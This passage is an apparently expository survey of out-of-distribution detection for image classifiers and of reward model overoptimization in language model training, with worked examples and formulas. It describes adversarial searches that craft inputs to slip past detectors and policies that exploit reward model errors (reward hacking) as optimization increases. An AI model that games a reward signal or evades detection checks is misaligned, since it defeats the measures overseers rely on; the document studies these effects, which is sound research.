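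These images are a deliberately hard selection, since people had already mistaken every one for a known class, and more than half show a close relative of the class on the original label. The results show how poorly detectors handle the images that look most like a known class, but they don't mean that detectors miss two thirds of all new objects. Older benchmarks also have the opposite error, because many of their "unfamiliar" images contain a known class, and a detector that correctly accepts them is marked wrong. Removing such images from a dataset of unusual species cut the lowest FPR95 for EVA02-L from 40.2% to 15.1%.

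#### Naming what might turn up

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which place images and text in a shared space and classify an image by comparing it with class names. Such a model can also compare the image with names outside the class list. If a(x, t) measures how well image x matches text t, the score is

S(x) = Σ_c a(x, t_c) / (Σ_c a(x, t_c) + Σ_m a(x, n_m))

where t_c are the names of the known classes and n_m are the extra names. An image that fits "Denison barb" better than any ImageNet class gets a low score.

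The results depend heavily on the list of extra names. With words from a general dictionary chosen to be far from the known classes, the eight models accepted an average of 74.6% of the unfamiliar images. When a language model instead suggested 20 close relatives of each known class, the average fell to 58.6%, and the best model accepted 51.3%. As a check, the researchers supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, and the average dropped to 13.8%. The models' features could therefore distinguish most of these objects from the known classes, but the models lacked a list of the right alternatives, which is hard to write for unforeseen objects.

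### Anomalies that resemble what the classifier looks for

Anomalies that look less like the training data can be harder to detect, contrary to what the terms near-OOD and far-OOD suggest. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that this happens frequently in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained classifiers to tell malignant from benign skin lesions using photographs without pen marks, then tested detectors on photographs with ink on the skin. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the reddish lesions, than for black ink, which doesn't. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

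The researchers tested 40 detectors on skin photographs containing ink or color charts and on industrial images. Most did worse when the anomaly's color was unlike that of the object the classifier had to examine. On the skin images, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 percentage points for methods based on hidden features and 1.5 points for methods based on the network's output or last layer. The better detectors tended to have somewhat larger drops, so a small drop isn't in itself a reason to choose a method.

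Two further tests make it unlikely that these differences came from the choice of photographs. In the first, the researchers digitally recolored the color charts, turning red ones black and black ones lesion-colored, and most detectors again did worse on the dissimilar colors. In the second, they trained networks to recognize enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart appears bright, and added small squares of varying brightness as anomalies. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was about 6% lower for dark squares than for bright ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, the pattern reversed, and AUROC was about 4% lower for bright squares. The squares were the same in both cases, so the difference came from what the networks had learned.

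Anthony and colleagues found that differences in ink color mostly moved the features along directions in which the training features already varied a lot. This may explain the gap, because the Mahalanobis formula gives less weight to such directions, which is why the point (2, 0) scored only 1 in the earlier example. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to color narrowed the gap for several detectors. Varying the colors of the training images worked less reliably, and strong variation lowered the classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points.

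The missed anomalies reduced the classifier's accuracy by about 20 percentage points for purple ink and about 9 for black ink. An engineer who tests a detector on one color of ink could therefore be misled about how it handles another.

### Inputs chosen to pass the detector

All these benchmarks use unfamiliar images encountered by chance, but a search succeeds if it finds just one image for which S(x) ≥ τ. If a detector rejects 99% of unfamiliar images, about five of 500 varied candidates should pass, even if the search doesn't use the scores to improve them. Logits, feature distances and ensemble disagreement all depend on the pixels, so a search can target any of them, as it can confidence.

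*Better the Devil you Know* (2019) reports that detectors, including ODIN, that caught about 85% of ordinary unfamiliar images missed up to 99.8% of deliberately altered ones. More recently, Stoica and colleagues describe current detectors as still highly susceptible to such attacks. They also point out that an attacker may raise the score of an unfamiliar image to get it accepted, or lower the score of a familiar one to cause a false alarm. Detectors that alter the input before scoring it, as ODIN does, tend to resist one kind of attack but remain vulnerable to the other.

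One defense adds random noise to many copies of an image, scores each copy, and takes the median, which a few extreme scores can't move far. Scores for unfamiliar images also tend to vary more from copy to copy, so the method gives a bonus to images with stable scores if their median is high enough. It improved AUROC under attack by up to 40 percentage points over earlier methods. Adding more noise makes the detector more robust but less accurate on unaltered images.

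A detector can make the search for misclassified images harder even if it can't prevent it. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* describes a detector that checks whether a classifier's answer stays the same under small changes to the image. When a search aimed both to change the answer and to keep it stable, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.09 with changes of up to 4 of 255 levels per pixel, and to 0.05 with up to 8. But only 6% and 9% of these attempts, respectively, changed the classifier's answer, so the search rarely achieved both goals. The paper didn't test stronger searches. The two goals may also conflict less when an unfamiliar image already gets the desired answer, because the search then only has to evade the detector.

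## Whether uncertainty about the label can reveal a new kind of input

Confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and most other detection scores come from networks that learned only to tell known classes apart. Li and colleagues argue that this limits all such scores, for the following reasons:

- Training gives a classifier a reason to learn features that separate its classes, but no reason to learn features that separate those classes from everything else.
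- The classifier's probabilities therefore measure label uncertainty, and distances between its features measure how typical an input is for the training task.
- A new input can have a confident label and typical features, and a familiar input can have an uncertain label or unusual features.
- Some detection errors will therefore remain, whatever formula a detector applies to the probabilities or features.

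The training loss does not rule out confident predictions on new kinds of input, so it is hard to argue that label uncertainty is guaranteed to reveal such inputs. But a network may learn features that happen to reveal them, so only experiments can show how large the remaining error is.

### What the features leave out

If a network gives two inputs the same features, no score computed from those features can tell them apart. Li and colleagues' network for classifying airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs and cats nearly the same features. It classified 95% of test images from these classes correctly, but the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on dogs was 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks.

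A network can separate two or three classes with few features, so these are unfavorable cases. Separating ImageNet's 1,000 classes requires many more. Li and colleagues tested how well the features of ImageNet networks distinguish new inputs from ImageNet images. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate the features of ImageNet images from those of one collection of new images, and tested it on other images from both sources. Ordinary detectors have no examples of the new images, so the researchers use the oracle's AUROC to estimate the best that any score based on these features could achieve, though a nonlinear oracle might do better. Even the oracle could not clearly separate ImageNet images from hard collections such as *ImageNet-OOD*, which Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2024) drew from classes outside the standard 1,000.

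Much of the Mahalanobis detector's error came instead from measuring deviations in every feature direction, although only a few directions distinguish any particular kind of new image. When Li and colleagues used the new images to pick between 32 and 256 directions and ignored the rest, AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But the directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognizing textures and plants.

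The best directions depend on the new images. As a simplified example, suppose the only feature is whether an image shows fur, and a third of the familiar images show cats, while the rest show airplanes and trucks. A detector that treats fur as unusual has an AUROC of 0.83 on dogs and 0.33 on tractors, counting ties as half. A detector that treats the absence of fur as unusual has an AUROC of 0.17 on dogs and 0.67 on tractors, so the familiar images alone don't determine which detector is better.

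#### How much an oracle proves

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested whether a detector fitted to unfamiliar images learns to recognize novelty or only the collection those images came from. They fitted a linear detector to the features of 11 ImageNet networks and six CIFAR-100 architectures. The unfamiliar images used for fitting came from the same collection as the test images in one test, and only from different collections in the other. The table gives the average AUROC in percent for both tests and for a distance-based score that uses no unfamiliar images.

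| Unfamiliar images used for fitting | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Same collection as in the test | 98.9 | 94.5 |
| Other collections only | 91.7 | 74.7 |

Most of the apparent gain came from recognizing the collection. An oracle like that of Li and colleagues has the same advantage, so ordinary detectors may be unable to close part of the gap without knowing where the new images will come from. On ImageNet, fitting to other collections still helped by 2.5 points, so some useful directions carry over.

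Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 tests on images, documents and text. A classifier trained on examples of the new class detected it with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector without such examples did as well. The size of the gap varied. On four types of business document, the best of three detectors reached 0.86 to 0.94, while the trained classifier reached 0.96 to 0.99. On newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while the trained classifier scored 0.88.

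One of Balachandran's detectors first scored 0.326 on memos, far worse than guessing, because the test mistakenly counted memos as new although the network had trained on them. After retraining without memos, the same detector scored 0.911. So a detector can fail a benchmark for reasons other than the limits that Li and colleagues describe.

In other cases the features do seem to lack the information. *MOOD*, the benchmark for predicting properties of materials, also includes classifiers trained on examples of the held-out materials. In three of its five tasks, even these had an average AUROC of 0.49 to 0.50. In the other two they reached 0.60, compared with about 0.52 for ordinary detectors.

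### What uncertainty about the label measures

ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although many photographs show several kinds of objects. Suppose a picture shows a keyboard and a mouse, and each is equally likely to be the official label. The best possible classifier gives each a probability of 50%. More data or better calibration would not raise its confidence, because 50% is correct. A detector that treats every input below 60% confidence as unfamiliar would reject this picture, even though it comes from the same source as the training data.

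Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such photographs and tested five networks on them. The networks were much less certain about these images than about other familiar ones. Scores based on the logits separated these images from the new classes in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

New inputs can also produce very little uncertainty. Logit scores had an average FPR95 of over 60% on the 14 ImageNet classifiers, which included large, recent models as well as older ones. When the score was plain confidence, the average FPR95 across three collections of new images was 66.5%. The maximum logit, the energy and the entropy of the probabilities did only slightly better, so a different formula for the same logits is unlikely to fix an error of this size.

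The researchers found the same problem in text with BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. BART was 96% accurate on familiar sentence pairs. At the usual threshold, logit scores accepted as familiar 95% to 96% of pairs written about image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia articles. But the caption pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so accepting them is a mistake only if the goal is to detect any change of source, even one that leaves the classifier's answers correct.

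### Whether the usual remedies help

Combining features with logits could help if the two kinds of score failed on different inputs. Li and colleagues added a Mahalanobis score to plain confidence and found that, for some networks, the sum detected textures better than either score alone. It had no clear advantage on plants or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features and logits, was similarly inconsistent. Neither part of a combined score detects a new image that has both typical features and a confident label.

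#### Outlier exposure and an extra class

Li and colleagues measured how much outlier exposure can lower accuracy when test images differ from the training images. They compared their CIFAR-10 network exposed to Tiny ImageNet with one trained normally, using distorted CIFAR-10 images and images of mostly the same kinds of objects from two other datasets. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. This may be partly because both of the other datasets contain many ImageNet images, which the exposed network had been trained to classify with low confidence. The result comes from one architecture and one set of outliers, so the drop could be smaller with others.

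Adding a class for "anything else" gives the network an output that directly represents novelty. If training uses equal numbers of familiar images and outliers, the ideal probability of that class is

p_out(x) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

where p_in is the density of familiar images and p_out is the density of the outliers used in training. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows that many methods trained on outliers estimate combinations of the same few quantities. They therefore all depend on how well the training outliers represent the new inputs that later arrive. This explains why the network trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class, recognized bottles as new but not hamsters.

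#### Ensembles and Bayesian methods

Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure how much predictions vary among networks that all fit the training data. Li and colleagues object that adding more data of the familiar kind reduces this variation, so the methods become less useful for detecting new kinds of input as the training set grows. If this variation measured novelty, no input could be new to a model trained on unlimited familiar data.

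In the earlier one-dimensional example of a Gaussian over the last layer, reducing the slope's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 raised confidence far from the data from about 0.85 to almost 1. The standard deviation usually shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so this reduction would take 100 times as much data. Li and colleagues saw the same trend when they put a Gaussian over the last layer of a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, detection got worse and approached that of a network with a single set of weights.

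This argument assumes that the training data determine the weights. If one pixel is black in every training image, adding more such images does not determine the weight on that pixel, and networks could still disagree about an image in which the pixel is bright. An ensemble could detect some new inputs even with unlimited familiar data, but training does not ensure that its members will disagree on the inputs that need detecting.

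Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that common measures of disagreement estimate regret, which is how much worse a classifier does on an input than the best possible classifier would. They compared 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of CIFAR-10 images that many people have labeled, which makes it possible to estimate regret directly. The methods ranked largely differently on identifying regret than on OOD detection, and some ranked near the top on one task and near the bottom on another. A method can therefore accurately measure how much a classifier would improve with more data but still detect new inputs poorly.

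#### Larger models and more data

Scale has helped more consistently. In the comparison of 14 classifiers, a ResNet-50 accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images by confidence and 80% by maximum logit. The largest network, the vision transformer DINOv2 ViT-G/14, was trained on internet-scale data and accepted 56% by confidence and 45% by maximum logit. For that network, the oracle's error was just over 5%, so its features contained most of the information needed to recognize the new images. The best ordinary detector still did much worse than the oracle.

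Li and colleagues also compared 54 networks and found that detection generally improved with ImageNet accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the pretraining data mattered more. Networks pretrained on the full ImageNet collection did especially well on ImageNet-OOD, but that collection contains the classes the test treats as new. Such pretraining is useful if the data cover the new things a deployed classifier will encounter. The result doesn't show that a network can detect things absent from all its training data.

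These gains support the many good benchmark results for detectors, such as the best classifier in the study by Rozumnyi and colleagues, which, with a suitable score, accepted only 1.2% of plant images. They are compatible with Li and colleagues' argument, which concerns the inputs that a detector still misses. A detector can miss many inputs when the new classes closely resemble known ones, as with the 64% acceptance rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

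### Why modeling the inputs doesn't settle it

A more direct approach is to estimate p_in(x), how common an input is among familiar ones, and reject inputs with low density. Generative models, which learn to produce examples like their training data, can provide such estimates. But the chance that an input is new also depends on how common it is among new inputs. If a share α of all inputs is new, Bayes' rule gives

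P(new | x) = α · p_out(x) / (α · p_out(x) + (1 − α) · p_in(x))

where p_out now describes the new inputs that actually arrive. This probability rises with the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x). Paplhám and colleagues point out that ranking inputs by this ratio is optimal, since no other score catches more new inputs at the same rate of false alarms.

Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with two normal distributions, both with a standard deviation of 1. Familiar inputs are centered at 0 and new ones at 2.

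| x | Density of familiar inputs | Density of new inputs | Ratio of new to familiar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 7.4 |

A detector that uses only the density of familiar inputs gives −2 and 2 the same score, although the ratio is about 3,000 times as high at 2. With a perfect model of the familiar inputs, its AUROC is 0.855. A worse model, wrongly centered at −1, raises the AUROC to 0.919, and moving the center further left brings it closer to 0.921, the best possible value.

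This works only because the new inputs are on the right. If they were centered at −2, the model centered at −1 would have an AUROC of 0.5, while the accurate model would still have 0.855. Someone who doesn't know where new inputs will appear therefore has good reason to prefer the accurate model, even though it isn't the best detector in either case.

Li and colleagues found similar conflicts on real images. They modeled the features of a ResNet-50 with one Gaussian per class, as the Mahalanobis detector does, and gradually replaced the measured covariance with the identity matrix. With each step, the model fitted familiar images less well but detected ImageNet-OOD better. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected plants reasonably well but failed badly on textures. It could often reconstruct texture images accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them.

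#### Density depends on how the data are described

Recording the same data on a different scale can also change an input's density. In the example above, −2 and 2 have equal density among the familiar inputs. If each value x is recorded as e^x instead, the density at the point that was −2 becomes about 55 times the density at the point that was 2. The ratio of new to familiar density at each point stays the same, because the change of scale multiplies both densities there by the same factor.

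Some researchers detect out-of-distribution inputs by typicality instead of density. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, almost every sample lies about 55 units (√3,072) from the origin. The origin has the highest density, but its distance of 0 is very atypical. It still looks typical if the detector checks the average of the coordinates, which is close to 0 for most samples too. The result therefore depends on which property the detector checks, and Li and colleagues see no general reason to prefer one property over another.

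The model's level of detail matters too. Suppose half the training images show dogs of 1,000 equally common breeds and half show cats of 10 equally common breeds. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of individual breeds would rate ordinary dogs as much less normal than ordinary cats. Modeling only the categories "dog" and "cat" would be better for detecting other animals, but it requires deciding in advance which differences count as new.

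In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik agree that low density is an unreliable sign of novelty and argue that likelihood ratios are a principled alternative. A ratio still requires an estimate of p_out. Meinke and Hein's combined classifier, for example, estimates it from a broad collection of unrelated images. This is a reasonable default, but the detector is optimal only for new inputs that resemble that collection.

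### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied mathematically when familiar examples alone are enough. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error as the number of familiar examples grows, for every combination of familiar and new inputs under consideration. In symbols, for every such combination D,

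E[R_D(A(S))] − min_h R_D(h) ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0

where A(S) is the detector that algorithm A produces from n familiar examples S, R_D is its expected error, and the minimum is over all allowed detectors h. (The exact definition uses an infimum, because a minimum may not exist, and the error also includes mistakes in classifying familiar inputs.)

Fang and colleagues proved that detection isn't learnable in general when familiar and new inputs overlap. The two normal distributions show why. The best detector rejects an input when

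x > 1 + ½ · ln((1 − α) / α)

The cutoff is 1 if half of all inputs are new and 3.3 if 1% are new. The familiar training examples are the same in both cases, so an algorithm has no way to choose the right cutoff.

AUROC doesn't depend on the share of new inputs, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved similar impossibility results for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. In the example with normal distributions, new inputs centered at 2 and at −2 require opposite rankings, and the familiar data don't indicate which one to use.

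Even without overlap, detection can be unlearnable. For detectors built from fully connected networks, the 2022 paper shows that detection is learnable in this setting exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are 256^3,072 possible color images of CIFAR-10's size. Without further assumptions, an image that resembles the training data but isn't in it could be either familiar or new, so an algorithm might have to be trained on most of the familiar images before it could safely accept them.

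*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) shows that detection is learnable under more realistic assumptions. One is that every new input is more than a fixed distance τ from every familiar one. A detector can then accept only inputs within τ of a training example, so it never accepts a new input, and it rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. The paper also proves that detection is learnable when familiar and new inputs don't overlap and the density of the familiar or the new inputs can't change abruptly. If the familiar inputs are also confined to a region of limited size, the same sample size is enough for all cases. Otherwise, the number of examples needed can vary without limit from case to case.

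Garov and Chaudhuri conclude that detection may be more feasible in theory than earlier results suggested. Their gap condition fits far-OOD images much better than near-OOD ones. Fang and colleagues likewise found that far-OOD detection is learnable under suitable conditions and left near-OOD detection open. But the gap must exist in the space where the detector measures distance. Photographs of cats and dogs may be well separated as images, yet a network that learned only to distinguish cats from vehicles can give cats and dogs similar features.

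### Detecting errors instead of novelty

Many users don't need to know whether an input is new, only whether the classifier's answer is wrong. Yang and colleagues call OOD detection "notoriously ill-defined" and distinguish detecting new classes from detecting failures. *TrustLoRA* (2025) defines the second goal as accepting only correctly classified inputs from known classes. The two goals call for different decisions on some inputs:

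| Input to the cat-dog classifier | Detecting new classes | Detecting failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear photograph of a cat, classified correctly | Accept | Accept |
| Ambiguous photograph of a dog, classified as a cat | Accept | Reject |
| Cartoon of a dog, classified correctly | Accept | Accept |
| Fox, confidently classified as a dog | Reject | Reject |

Rejecting ambiguous photographs is often right when the goal is to avoid errors, so some of the behavior that Li and colleagues criticize in logit scores is useful. Paplhám and colleagues show that the best score for this goal is the expected loss of the classifier's answer, which includes label uncertainty. Krumpl and colleagues found that plain confidence tends to reject misclassified familiar images, which is also an advantage here. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) proposes assessing both kinds of error together, since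 a deployed classifier encounters both.

Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a change in the inputs should affect the classifier at all. A hospital may want correct diagnoses from a new scanner more than a warning that the scanner is new. Network designers deliberately make predictions insensitive to such changes, which also makes the predictions less useful for detecting them. The choice of goal makes no difference for the fox. The classifier gives it a wrong label with high confidence, and label uncertainty and the features may both lack the information needed to detect it.

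## How optimizing a score seeks out its errors

When a policy learns from a classifier's score, inputs that score too high become more common. Errors don't have this effect when the classifier only labels images, since confidently labeling a fox as a dog doesn't make foxes more common. A reward model's accuracy is an average over the answers in its test set, which usually resemble what the policy writes before training. That average is a much weaker guide to how accurately the reward model scores what the policy writes afterward, because training selects those answers partly for its errors.

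The proxy reward is the score that training raises, and the true reward is the quality that score stands for. Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls.

### Picking the best of n answers

The simplest way to optimize a reward model is best-of-n sampling. A language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score. The language model's weights stay fixed, but the answers users see come from a different distribution than its unfiltered answers.

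Suppose the true reward of a random answer follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution, so the proxy reward has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Given two random answers, this reward model scores the better one higher 75% of the time.

The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The proxy reward has a standard deviation of 1.41, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an expected proxy reward of 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55. Its expected true reward is only half of that, 1.77, because true reward and error have the same variance. The other half is error, even though the errors of all 100 answers average about zero.

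Now suppose one answer in 1,000 is a false positive, a bad answer that the reward model scores as good, with a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −2. A batch of n answers contains at least one false positive with probability 1 − 0.999^n, and when it does, a false positive is almost always selected.

| n | Chance of a false positive | Proxy reward | True reward | True reward without false positives |
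| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.25 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.41 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 8.01 | −0.42 | 2.29 |

The true reward peaks at about 1.43 when n is around 70. By n = 10,000, nearly every batch contains a false positive, and the true reward is −2.00.

The false positives would be hard to detect with an ordinary accuracy test. They appear in about 0.2% of random pairs, so they lower the reward model's accuracy from 75.0% to 74.9%. In a test with 1,000 pairs, chance alone typically shifts the measured accuracy by more than a percentage point.

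### Ordinary noise and extreme failures

The example combines two effects, both called Goodhart's law after the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) separates them using an existing taxonomy.

The first effect, regressional Goodhart, is selection on ordinary noise. If the true reward V and the error X are independent and normal with mean 0, an answer with proxy reward u has an expected true reward of

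E[V | u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

In the example, the fraction is 1/2. If the error had a standard deviation of 3, the fraction would be 1/10, and the answer with the highest proxy reward out of 100 would have a true reward of only 0.79 on average. Noise of this kind makes selection much less effective, but a higher proxy reward still means a higher expected true reward because the fraction is always positive.

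The second effect, extremal Goodhart, is the selection of failures at the top of the range, where the training data had few or no examples and the relationship between proxy and true reward changes. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep raising the score for length far beyond the point where extra length helps.

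In the example, only extreme failures can make the true reward fall, and reducing the ordinary noise wouldn't prevent this. Even if the reward model scored every other answer perfectly, the false positives would lower the true reward at n = 1,000 from 3.24 to −0.07.

How far the true reward falls depends on how bad the false positives are. If their true reward averaged 0, the same as a random answer's, the expected true reward would drop from 1.60 at n = 100 to 0.84 at n = 1,000 and then approach 0. The true reward falls below its starting point only because the false positives are in fact worse than a random answer.

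### KL divergence and the KL penalty

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimization by how far the policy has moved in KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. For a policy π and the reference policy π₀ that it started from, this is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where the sum runs over all possible answers y and the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the policies are identical. If a policy had two equally likely answers and training shifts them to 90% and 10%, the KL divergence is 0.37. Raising one answer from a probability of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, while scaling down the others in proportion, also costs 0.37. The formula contains only probabilities, so the cost is the same whether that answer has a proxy reward of 10 or 1,000.

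For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence of the best of n answers from a single random answer can be derived by ranking all possible answers by proxy reward on a scale u from 0 to 1. A random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The highest-ranked of n random answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its density is n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average of log(n · u^(n−1)) for that answer. Since its log u averages −1/n, the result is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

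*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model has two possible answers, each with probability 1/2, the true KL divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, which is plausible for long answers.

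With the KL penalty, reinforcement learning maximizes

E[r(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the proxy reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r(y)/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. The table applies this to the example with false positives.

| λ | Share of false positives | KL | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
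| 4 | 1.1% | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| 2.5 | 4.5% | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 10.4% | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 89.0% | 5.91 | −1.67 |

A strong KL penalty keeps false positives rare but also prevents most of the improvement. The highest true reward it allows is about 0.29, compared with 1.43 for best-of-n. With λ = 1, the policy is as far from its starting point in KL divergence as best-of-1,000, but its true reward is much lower. Best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, so a false positive is no more likely to be chosen with a proxy reward of 1,000 than with 10. Under the KL penalty, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its proxy reward, so the probability of a false positive depends heavily on the size of the error.

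*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes KL control as a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can move toward the proxy's errors but does not correct them.

### Measuring overoptimization

Gao and colleagues studied overoptimization using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting enough human judgments would have been very expensive. They treated the gold model's scores as the true reward. They used the gold model to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. Finally, they optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using both best-of-n sampling and PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm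 that limits how much each update changes the policy.

The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward continued to rise. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fit the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Its formula can't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

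The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions agreed with results up to n = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10.

They think ordinary noise lowers α, because it makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward from the beginning. They attribute the later decline, which β describes, mainly to extreme failures. The value of β decreased smoothly as the proxy got larger, so larger proxies could withstand more optimization before the gold reward fell. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

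KL divergence turned out to be a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n. For the same change in gold reward, the divergence was far larger with reinforcement learning, both while the reward was rising and while it was falling. KL divergence can also increase because the policy changes in ways unrelated to the reward.

#### The penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues also varied the strength of the KL penalty and found that it did not change the gold reward at a given KL divergence. The penalty only made the policy settle at a lower divergence, much as stopping training sooner would have. It also raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold reward. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. PPO also limits each update relative to a recent version of the policy, so even the runs without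 a KL penalty were somewhat constrained.

The gold model is also a reward model, so the experiment doesn't measure the gap between the labels people give and what they want. If annotators prefer answers that only look correct, a policy could overoptimize even against a perfect model of their choices.

#### Training without a separate reward model

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the annotators' comparisons. It treats λ · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as the reward of answer y and adjusts the policy until these implied rewards predict the annotators' choices.

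*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and seven penalty strengths. As the KL divergence grew, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones rose and then fell. With weak penalties, this share peaked after a quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve and a parabola in d both fit the results well, so the results don't favor either formula.

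The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, and its implied rewards depended much more on answer length than the larger models' did. Training without a separate reward model therefore doesn't avoid that model's errors, because the policy still has to generalize from the same limited comparisons.

### How much a given amount of data allows

More comparisons led to higher gold rewards in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but they couldn't describe the effect as neatly as that of model size. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, revised the picture with a formula that includes both the number of comparisons M and the KL budget K, the largest divergence allowed. They found that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

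√(min{log M, K})

so whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit.

Their theory treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of these answers is relevant to any given prompt. They proved that no policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof gives a separate limit for each quantity. For the KL budget, a general inequality shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The smallest value of this bound is σ√(2K). Best-of-100 with a perfect reward model comes close to this limit. Its KL divergence is 3.62, so with σ = 1 the limit is 2.69, and the gain is 2.51.

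The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the others, so the policy can't do better than to find the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers in the data. The limit follows because the expected maximum of m standard normal draws is at most √(2 log m). It rises very slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4.

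Aouad and colleagues also proved that a proxy can come within a constant factor of the bound. Their proxy gives each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons. The policy's expected true reward then equals its expected proxy reward, so optimizing the proxy further can't lower the expected true reward. The theorem describes the highest gain the data can support, but it doesn't explain why the true reward falls when a policy is optimized against an ordinary reward model.

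#### The test with a larger gold model

To test the dependence on M, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in 300 pairs per prompt. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained proxy, the researchers recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192.

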